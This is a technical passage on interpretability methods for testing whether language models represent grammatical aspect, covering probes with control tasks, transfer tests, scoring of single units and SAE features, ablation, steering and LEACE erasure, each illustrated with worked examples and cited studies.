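A baseline probe on the embedding layer measures how well the words alone predict aspect. Probes by Klerings and colleagues showed that in English the words are nearly enough to predict it, so later layers can improve the prediction only slightly.

Subtracting the baseline score from a later layer's score can underestimate what the later layer contributes, because that layer may have lost some information about the words while gaining something new. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving a second probe both the baseline and the layer:

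new information = H(aspect | words) − H(aspect | words, layer)

H is the uncertainty about aspect that remains when a probe makes the best use of its input. Suppose 0.40 bits remain with the words alone, 0.40 with the layer alone and 0.15 with both. Subtracting the first two scores gives zero, which suggests that the layer adds nothing, but the formula gives 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 bits of new information from the layer.

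Whether a gain is large depends on how much room there was for improvement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain by the gap between a floor (what the baseline information can predict) and a ceiling (what the full input can predict). If the words alone explain 90% of the variation in some property and the full sentence explains 100%, a layer that raises the figure to 95% has achieved half of the possible gain.

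A more direct solution is to use pairs of sentences with identical words:

- The man who had left was singing.
- The man who was singing had left.

The main verb is progressive in the first sentence and perfect in the second. For models such as Llama, the sum of the word vectors is the same in both, so a probe on that sum can't score above 50% on such pairs. Any success at a later layer must come from information about word order or grammar. The probe could still learn to rely only on the last verb, so some items should have the main verb earlier, as in "The man was singing when the woman who had left returned".

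### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it wherever the word occurs. "Leaving" might always be class A, while "left" and "sleeping" are always class B. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. They then calculate

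selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model older than BERT. The table shows two kinds of probe.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network did 0.1 points better on the real task but was much better at memorising, so its score reveals less about ELMo.

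Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily in the first layer. Probes for aspect could benefit from this too, so high accuracy in an early layer doesn't mean that the layer represents aspect best.

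The control task needs words that occur in both the training and the test data. If all the test verbs are new, the probe can't have memorised their random labels, and control accuracy falls to chance for any probe. The researcher should therefore run the control task on a separate split whose training and test data share verbs.

A control for a probe should assign random labels according to whatever pattern the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. For aspect, the first control would give all sentences with the same verb, such as "leave", one random label, and the second would shuffle the labels "perfect" and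 "progressive" among those sentences. A probe that scores higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones can distinguish the two aspects of a single verb.

Control tasks don't work for the four phase adverbs "still", "already", "no longer" and "not yet". They can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and each split matches a real distinction (whether the state holds now, held earlier or has changed).

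A probe can have high selectivity even if the representation does not encode the property being tested. A probe that had learned "already" from the invented sample would score 90%, and if it scored only 60% on random labels for verbs, its selectivity would be 30 points. The control rules out memorised verbs but not reliance on a word that accompanies the perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore overstates the evidence by treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

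Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task with random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed to predict random labels. This objection is reasonable, since the labels depend only on the word and activations usually identify the word.

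### Testing one marker with another

The controls described so far rule out particular shortcuts. A transfer test checks for something that two different markers share, by training a probe on one marker and testing it on the other without retraining.

For tense, one could train a probe on sentences that contrast "was" with "will be", then test it on verbless phrases such as "the meeting yesterday" and "the meeting tomorrow". Klerings and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether "he was" and "yesterday" share a representation.

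For ongoing states, the researcher could train a probe on "She was working" and "She had worked", then test it on "She was still ill" and "She was no longer ill". Neither test sentence has "-ing" or a perfect verb form. A probe that succeeds may distinguish what holds at the reference time from what is over. It might also be detecting the negative meaning of "no longer", which the researcher can check with "She had recovered from her illness" and "She remained ill".

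Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The probe may have found the right direction but have the wrong threshold, because adverbs shift all the activations. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

The new task may also be hard for any probe, so *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post, compares a transferred probe with probes trained directly on the new data set. If guessing scores 50%, the transferred probe 70% and the direct probe 90%, the transferred probe has achieved half of the direct probe's improvement over guessing.

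Researchers should also compare a probe's transfer at later layers with its transfer at the embedding layer. "Yesterday" and "was" may have similar word vectors because they often occur together in text. If the probe transfers just as well at the embedding layer, the later layers may not have built a shared representation of the past.

Testing a probe on a second language helps control for spelling. Spanish is a convenient first choice because it has close equivalents of the English forms. *Estaba saliendo* means "she was leaving", *había salido* means "she had left", and *ya* and *todavía* mean "already" and "still". A probe that works on both languages can't depend on "-ing" or the spelling of "already". If the probe fails on Spanish, the model may represent the two languages differently, or it may be worse at Spanish. Distance between languages also matters, since Tumurchuluun and colleagues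 found that tense transferred best within a language family.

### Scoring a single neuron or feature

All these tests also apply to a single unit. The simplest method is to treat the unit as a classifier that predicts "perfect" whenever it is active. Precision is the share of sentences activating the unit that are perfect, and recall is the share of perfect sentences that activate it. The F1 score combines the two.

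In the invented sample, a unit that responds only to "already" would have precision and recall of 0.9, so it would look like a good detector of the perfect. In the crossed design, both would fall to 0.5. The next table gives the share of sentences in each cell on which each of four hypothetical units is active.

| Unit responds to | was leaving | was already leaving | had left | had already left | Precision | Recall | F1 |
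|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Already" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Already" in a perfect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last two units have the same F1 score, although one is highly specific and the other is useless. The firing rate in each cell distinguishes them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses such rates to find features specific to one language. It assigns each feature to every language in which the feature fires at close to its highest rate, then keeps only the features assigned to one language. The same rule would work with cells in place of languages.

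Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many SAE features are active very frequently, and that these features often carry meaningful information. High recall alone is therefore weak evidence that a frequently active feature represents the perfect.

A unit that does well in the crossed design should also be tested on ordinary text, where perfects are rarer. Suppose 100 of 20,000 tokens are verbs in the perfect, and the unit is active on all of them and on 1% of the other tokens. It is then active on 199 tokens that aren't perfects, so only about a third of the tokens that activate it are perfects.

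Many neurons are never exactly zero, so they need slightly different treatment. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes two solutions. Researchers can choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as active and measure how much its active cases overlap with the cases that have the property, or they can use the activation itself as a score and calculate average precision across all thresholds.

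Among thousands of units, some will fit a small data set by chance, so researchers should choose the unit on one set of sentences and score it on another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this principle by selecting SAE features separately within each training split.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, checked their selection in another way, by repeating it on two halves of the data. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same in both halves. When they gave random labels to correct sentences, the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance. This shows that the selection wasn't due to chance, but the check wouldn't reveal a confound,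 because a search for "perfect" units in the invented sample would find the "already" unit in both halves.

### How well sparse features work as probes

If sparse autoencoder (SAE) features correspond to a model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should do well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with 113 classification tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They then used validation data to choose between this probe and five ordinary methods that used the full activations. The SAE probe won on only 14 tasks, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. It also didn't help on average when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

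Some of the best single features relied on the same kind of shortcut as the "already" classifier. One distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on punctuation, and the AI texts in that data set were more likely to end with a full stop. Balancing the endings would probably have removed most of the feature's advantage.

Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden this limitation. A feature for "already" or "still" could also fail to carry over to other languages.

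The weakness may come partly from the sparse autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained several types on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so they could compare each learned feature with the correct direction. No type recovered the directions perfectly, and changing the number of features active at once raised either precision or recall but lowered the other. An autoencoder may therefore lack a clean feature for the progressive even if the model has a clean direction for it.

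An ordinary linear probe is thus better for finding out whether a layer contains information about aspect. SAE features are more useful afterwards, for finding out what the probe might be relying on.

### Interpreting the results

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that a linear probe measures only whether a straight boundary can separate the classes at one layer. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in another form or at another token.

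Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-70m, a very small model, in which more SAE features mark plural nouns than affect the verb's form when researchers alter them. A probe only reads activations, so it can't show which features affect the verb, however well it controls for words.

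Within that limit, different patterns of results support different conclusions.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on ordinary sentences, chance once "already" is balanced | The probe learned "already" |
| High accuracy on new verbs, no gain over the embedding layer | The words and endings are enough to predict aspect |
| Above chance on sentence pairs with identical words | The activations contain information about word order or grammar |
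| Above chance before the verb, with varied opening words | The model expects a particular verb form |
| Success on English verb forms, failure on "still" and on Spanish | The probe probably detects English forms, unless direct probes fail there too |
| Transfer from "-ing" to "still" and to Spanish, better than at the embedding layer | The activations share a distinction close to "holds at the reference time" |
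| A unit active on "already" in every tense and aspect | The unit represents the word, or the change that it implies |
| A unit active on "had left" but not on "hadn't left" | The unit may represent completion, if it is also active on "She was gone" |
| Failure on every test | A linear probe can't read the property at that layer and token |

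## Ablation and steering experiments that test what a unit is used for

To find out whether a model uses a unit to choose between "had left" and "were leaving", researchers have to change the unit and see what happens. Suppose a researcher has found a unit that is active on "already". It may only detect the word, it may help the model choose a tense or an aspect, or it may carry the implication that things were different before. A test could work like this:

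1. Write prompts that stop just before the verb, such as "When Ben arrived, the guests already". Choose the unit with half of them and keep the other half for the test.
2. Run the intact model and record the log-probabilities of four continuations: "had left", "have left", "were leaving" and "are leaving".
3. Ablate the unit at "already" and record the same four values.
4. Ask the model questions about complete sentences, with and without the ablation, to see whether it still draws the right conclusions from "already".
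5. Repeat the test with control interventions that shouldn't affect tense or aspect.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split their items in this way in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*. People usually continue "Gary scared Anna because" with "he" and "Gary feared Anna because" with "she". The researchers used half of the items to find the 50 neurons in GPT-2-XL that most favoured the expected word. On the other half, setting these neurons to zero lowered the model's average preference for that word from 0.60 to 0.04, while setting 50 random neurons to zero lowered it only to 0.57. The result holds for new sentences, but some effect was likely because the researchers had chosen neurons that promote the expected word. Similarly, ablating a unit chosen for promoting "had left" will probably lower the model's preference for "had left", so the other three continuations are more informative.

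### Scoring tense and aspect separately

The four log-probabilities give one score for tense and one for aspect:

T = ½ [(had left − have left) + (were leaving − are leaving)]

A = ½ [(had left − were leaving) + (have left − are leaving)]

T is positive if the model favours the past over the present, and A is positive if it favours the perfect over the progressive. The values in this table are invented.

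| | Intact model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| had left | −2 | −3 |
| have left | −5 | −5.5 |
| were leaving | −4 | −3 |
| are leaving | −6 | −5.5 |
| **T** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **A** | 1.5 | 0 |

With natural logarithms, a T of 2.5 means that the past forms are on average about 12 times as likely as the present ones. The ablation leaves that ratio unchanged. An A of 1.5 means that the perfect is about 4.5 times as likely as the progressive, and the ablation removes this preference. We'd expect this pattern from a unit for aspect.

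The two scores, T and A, can make a unit that promotes only one form look as if it carries both tense and aspect. If ablation had lowered "had left" from −2 to −4 and changed nothing else, T would have fallen to 1.5 and A to 0.5. The four separate values would show that only the past perfect changed.

In a test that compares forms of "have" with forms of "be", a unit that promotes "have" in any use would look like a unit for the perfect. Researchers can check for this with "had drinks" and "were hungry", which contain the same verbs but are neither perfect nor progressive. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, by Jacob Solinsky and Serguei Pakhomov, warns that a study of singular and plural verbs shouldn't rely on "is/are" or "has/have" alone, because units for the progressive and the perfect also affect them. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore measured 367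 verbs. A test of aspect also needs many verbs.

### What to replace the activation with

Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many sentences, and resampled ablation gives it the value it had on another, randomly chosen sentence. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. For a pair of sentences that differ in one property, the "dose" of a replacement value *v* is

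λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the unit's activations on the two sentences, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on a sentence in the perfect and 3 on its progressive partner, so that *m* is 4 and Δ is −2.

| Replacement in the perfect sentence | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Mean of a balanced set | 4 | 0 |
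| Value from the progressive partner | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

A dose of 0 removes the contrast, and a dose of −1 reverses it. Zero ablation overshoots here because it pushes the unit well past its normal value for the progressive. In the progressive sentence, it lowers the activation from 3 to 0, which strengthens the progressive signal. The value of A would probably fall in both sentences, and a researcher could mistake the effect of overshooting for a loss of aspect information.

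Mean ablation avoids this only if the reference sentences are balanced. If 80% of them are progressive, the mean shifts towards the progressive, to 3.4. Resampled ablation uses realistic values, but the result depends on which sentences the researcher draws from, so a stable average requires many draws. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that even a good mean gives each pair a different dose, which can be very large if the two activations are close together.

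Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens. But the researcher has to keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. An activation *h* is the sum of the autoencoder's reconstruction and an error. Replacing *h* with the reconstruction, minus one feature, would remove the error as well. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders explained 80 to 90% of the variance in nearly all the parts of the model they covered, so the error contained most of the remaining 10 to 20%. Liu and Deng instead subtract only the feature's own contribution:

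*h*(new) = *h* − *z d*

where *z* is the feature's activation and *d* is the vector it writes. The error stays in place, so it can't be responsible for a change in T or A.

### Swapping activations between paired sentences

A researcher can also run the model on two sentences that differ in one respect and copy the unit's activation from one run into the other. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this with pairs such as "The man that the dog bites" and its plural version with "men", which have the same number of tokens. They measured the effect of a swap as a share of the difference between the two sentences:

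share = (score after the swap − original score) / (partner's score − original score)

For "already", the pair could be "When Ben arrived, the guests already" and the same prompt with "probably" in place of "already". Suppose A is 1.5 with "already" and 0.5 with "probably". If replacing the unit's value in the "already" run with its value from the "probably" run lowers A to 1.0, the share is 0.5, so half of the adverb's effect on aspect depends on this unit.

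It helps to swap in both directions because the results can differ. In Gemma-2-2B, giving the main plural feature its singular value moved the verb score 47 to 110% of the way from plural to singular, depending on sentence type. The opposite swap moved it only 25 to 37% of the way to plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model treats the singular as the default and marks only the plural, although swaps in Llama-3.1-8B didn't show the same asymmetry. If a model treats the progressive as the marked form, removing a progressive feature could have a larger effect than adding one.

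### Erasing a property with LEACE

A model may spread aspect over so many units that removing one has little effect. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, short for "least-squares concept erasure", that removes everything a linear classifier could use to identify a property. It builds on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing from the activations if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. The method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

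*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all sentences. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from the activation. If the activations for sentences in the perfect aspect have mean (3, 2) and those for an equal number of progressive sentences have mean (1, 0), both groups have mean (2, 1) after the subtraction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values.

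Later layers could recompute the aspect from "had" and "left". To prevent this, *LEACE* applies the method to every layer in turn, fitting each step to the activations that earlier steps have changed.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one dimension is 1 or −1, equally often, for the perfect and always 0 for the progressive. Both averages are 0, so LEACE does not change this dimension, but a classifier that squares the value could separate the two aspects perfectly. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) therefore interprets its erasure results as reduced access for linear classifiers, not as the absence of the information. After erasing syntax, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) trained new probes to check that the syntax was gone, and tested word-for-word translation, which got only slightly worse, to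 check that other information remained.

Unbalanced data can make LEACE erase tense along with aspect. If 80% of the perfect sentences but only 20% of the progressive ones are in the past tense, the average activations for the two aspects also differ because of tense. Balancing tense across the two aspects solves this. If that isn't possible, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) might help, since it erases one property while preserving the activations' covariance with another label, such as tense.

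Balanced data can also hide a signal from LEACE. Suppose a dimension is higher for the perfect in past-tense sentences and lower by the same amount in present-tense ones. Its overall averages for perfect and non-perfect sentences are equal, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, even though it indicates aspect within each tense. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing a property across a whole data set from erasing it within each subgroup.

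### Predictions for an "already" unit

T and A measure which verb the model chooses, so testing how the model interprets "already" requires a third score. The researcher could give the model the sentence "When the bell rang, the guests were already leaving" and ask "Had they begun to leave before the bell?" The progressive alone suggests that they had, so the score should measure how much adding "already" increases the model's preference for "yes".

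A reversed question, such as "Did they begin to leave only after the bell?", is also needed. Ahmad and colleagues found that a single neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", accounted for 53% of the model's total effect on a true/false task. Ablating such a neuron would change the answer to the first question even if the model still represented the guests' departure correctly. M is the preference for "yes" on the first question minus the preference for "yes" on the reversed one, so a general push towards "yes" cancels out. The researchers also kept only pairs that the model had judged correctly before the intervention, which makes sense here too.

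The table shows what ablating the unit should do under four hypotheses. "Repeating the word" means copying a sentence that contains "already". The last column uses "By the time the bell rang, the guests were leaving", which also implies an earlier start but doesn't contain "already".

| The unit carries | Repeating the word | T | A | M with "already" | M with "by the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
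| The word "already" | Less likely | Little change | May fall | May fall | No change |
| The phase meaning | Little change | Little change | May fall | Falls | Falls |
| Aspect | No change | No change | Moves towards 0 | Little change | Little change |
| Tense | No change | Moves towards 0 | No change | Little change | Little change |

A drop in A doesn't by itself support the aspect hypothesis. "Already" often accompanies the perfect, so a model that can no longer detect the word may also become less likely to write "had left". A unit for aspect should also matter in prompts without the adverb, such as "By the time Ben arrived, the guests". If the unit is inactive there, or if ablating it leaves A unchanged, it more likely represents the word or its phase meaning. M can then help distinguish between the word and its phase meaning. Ablating a word detector may lower M when the sentence contains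 "already", because the model needs to detect the word to interpret it, but it shouldn't affect M when the sentence uses "by the time" instead.

Steering can't replace this comparison. Adding the unit's direction at "probably" could make "had left" more likely under three of the four hypotheses, because the model might respond as it does to "already". Steering can also reveal an ability that the model doesn't use in the sentences of interest. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value after prompts such as "The dogs that the cat sees". But in unaltered runs, the feature tracked whether the noun inside the clause ("cat") was singular or plural. They concluded that the model doesn't use the feature to make the main verb agree with "dogs".

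### Controls

A fair control for removing the aspect direction subtracts a random vector of the same length as the removed component. This shows how much any change of that size would affect the scores. Removing the same number of random directions instead can change the activation far less. For example, if an activation has length 10 and 4,096 dimensions, its component along a random direction is typically about 0.16. If its component along the aspect direction is 3, removing the aspect direction changes the activation about 19 times as much, so a fair control would subtract a random vector of length 3.

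Solinsky and Pakhomov used random vectors as a control when they ablated the features of one attention head's autoencoder, one at a time. Ablation more than halved the connection between a plural-noun feature and a plural-verb feature for 11.0% of the autoencoder's features (more than a hundred) and for 11.6% of the random vectors. Because the two rates were so similar, the researchers stopped using that kind of autoencoder.

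The second control is an unrelated grammatical category, such as number. The researcher can compare the model's preference for "were leaving" over "was leaving" after "the guests". Intervening on an aspect unit shouldn't change this preference. Related forms also need testing, because T and A cover only four of the twelve English combinations of tense and aspect. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) runs a comparable test in German, measuring how interventions on changes between definite articles affect the whole table of genders and cases. A similar test in English would show whether a supposed unit for the perfect also affects "will have left".

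The third control is general loss, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. The total probability of the four continuations is also a quick check. In the invented example, it falls from 16% to 11%, so the model still writes these forms fairly often. If it had fallen to 0.01%, T and A would be comparing continuations that the model almost never produces. Solinsky and Pakhomov include this check in their score, which they reduce when an intervention changes how likely the model is to use a verb in either form.

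### When other components hide an effect

Ablating an important unit sometimes changes the output less than expected because other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual attention heads in later layers, across several model families and on ordinary text. This compensation still left a small but noticeable change in the output.

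Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components counteract the important unit all the time, rather than switching on in response to damage, and that ablation merely removes what they were counteracting. Suppose a unit adds 3 to A and a later component subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Without the unit, the later component might add 1 instead. A then falls only from 2 to 1, although the unit was contributing 3.

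They tested this on a true/false task in four models, looking at 81 later components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. When the researchers changed the main neurons, 68 of these components responded reliably, and 52 of those 68 counteracted the main neurons. The responses were nearly linear. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

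This is good evidence against an emergency mechanism, at least for that task. It is unknown whether components oppose each other in the same way when a model chooses "had left" over "were leaving". The proportion of opposing components may also differ elsewhere, because the researchers selected the 81 for their vocabulary.

A researcher can check for compensation by ablating the unit while holding all later components at their values from the intact run. In the example, A would then fall from 2 to −1, a drop of 3, which is the unit's full contribution. Ordinary ablation is still the right measure of how much the model's behaviour depends on the unit. This check could test Tumurchuluun and colleagues' suggestion that removing their tense features had so little effect because the model compensated.

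### One meaning split over several features

An SAE can also divide one property among several features. At Pythia-70m's embedding layer, Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight plural features that affected the verb in sentences such as "The dogs that the cat sees". One activated most strongly on words for people, such as "children" and "soldiers", another on objects such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words about art, religion and learning. Deeper in the model, they found pairs of features that behaved almost identically, and they suspect the SAE had split single features in two.

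The eight features' shares of the change from plural to singular add up to 3.6, although the whole change is 1 by definition. The shares therefore overlap and don't show how much each feature contributes independently. The larger models had fewer relevant features, and one feature dominated in each.

If a model has one progressive feature for "leaving" and another for "cooking", a test that uses only "leave" will find the first, and researchers may label it a unit for departures. If two features both mark "leaving" as progressive, removing either one could leave the effect intact, while removing both eliminates it. Researchers should therefore ablate features that are active on the same sentences first singly and then together, and compare the results with those of an equally large change to random features.

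LEACE provides a reference point for feature ablations. If erasing aspect with LEACE lowers A by 1.5 and ablating one feature lowers it by 0.3, the feature accounts for about a fifth of the effect of the linearly readable information at that layer. Ablating more features should bring the drop closer to 1.5. If it doesn't, the autoencoder has probably missed part of what the model uses.

### Damage that looks like a specific effect

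A badly damaged model may assign similarly low probabilities to all four continuations. T and A then both approach 0, as they would if the researcher had removed a unit for both tense and aspect. The risk of this is especially high with methods that remove many directions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares iterative null-space projection, LEACE and mean projection as ways of removing grammatical information from BERT. Katinskaia and Yangarber used iterative null-space projection to find their Russian aspect directions. Mean projection removes the direction between each class's average and the average of the other classes. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted unmasked words after the researchers removed information about grammatical roles, such as subject and object. Its accuracy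 beforehand was 94%.

| Method | Projections | Accuracy after removing roles | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative null-space projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The first row has by far the largest drop in the table, but random removal caused an even larger drop, so this result can't show that BERT relied on grammatical roles. The smaller drops in the other rows are better evidence, although the random controls match the number of projections but not the size of the change. This problem should be less severe for a property with two values, such as Russian aspect, for which Katinskaia and Yangarber used only 20 directions.

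Two methods that completely erase a property can differ in how much other information they destroy. When *LEACE* erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder method raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90). An experiment that used only the cruder method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

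Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct grammatical labels back to the altered model. If accuracy fell only because the labels were missing, restoring them should bring it back. Accuracy for grammatical roles returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after iterative null-space projection. A researcher could run the same test on aspect by erasing it and then supplying a "perfect" or "progressive" label at each verb. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure probably removed something besides aspect.
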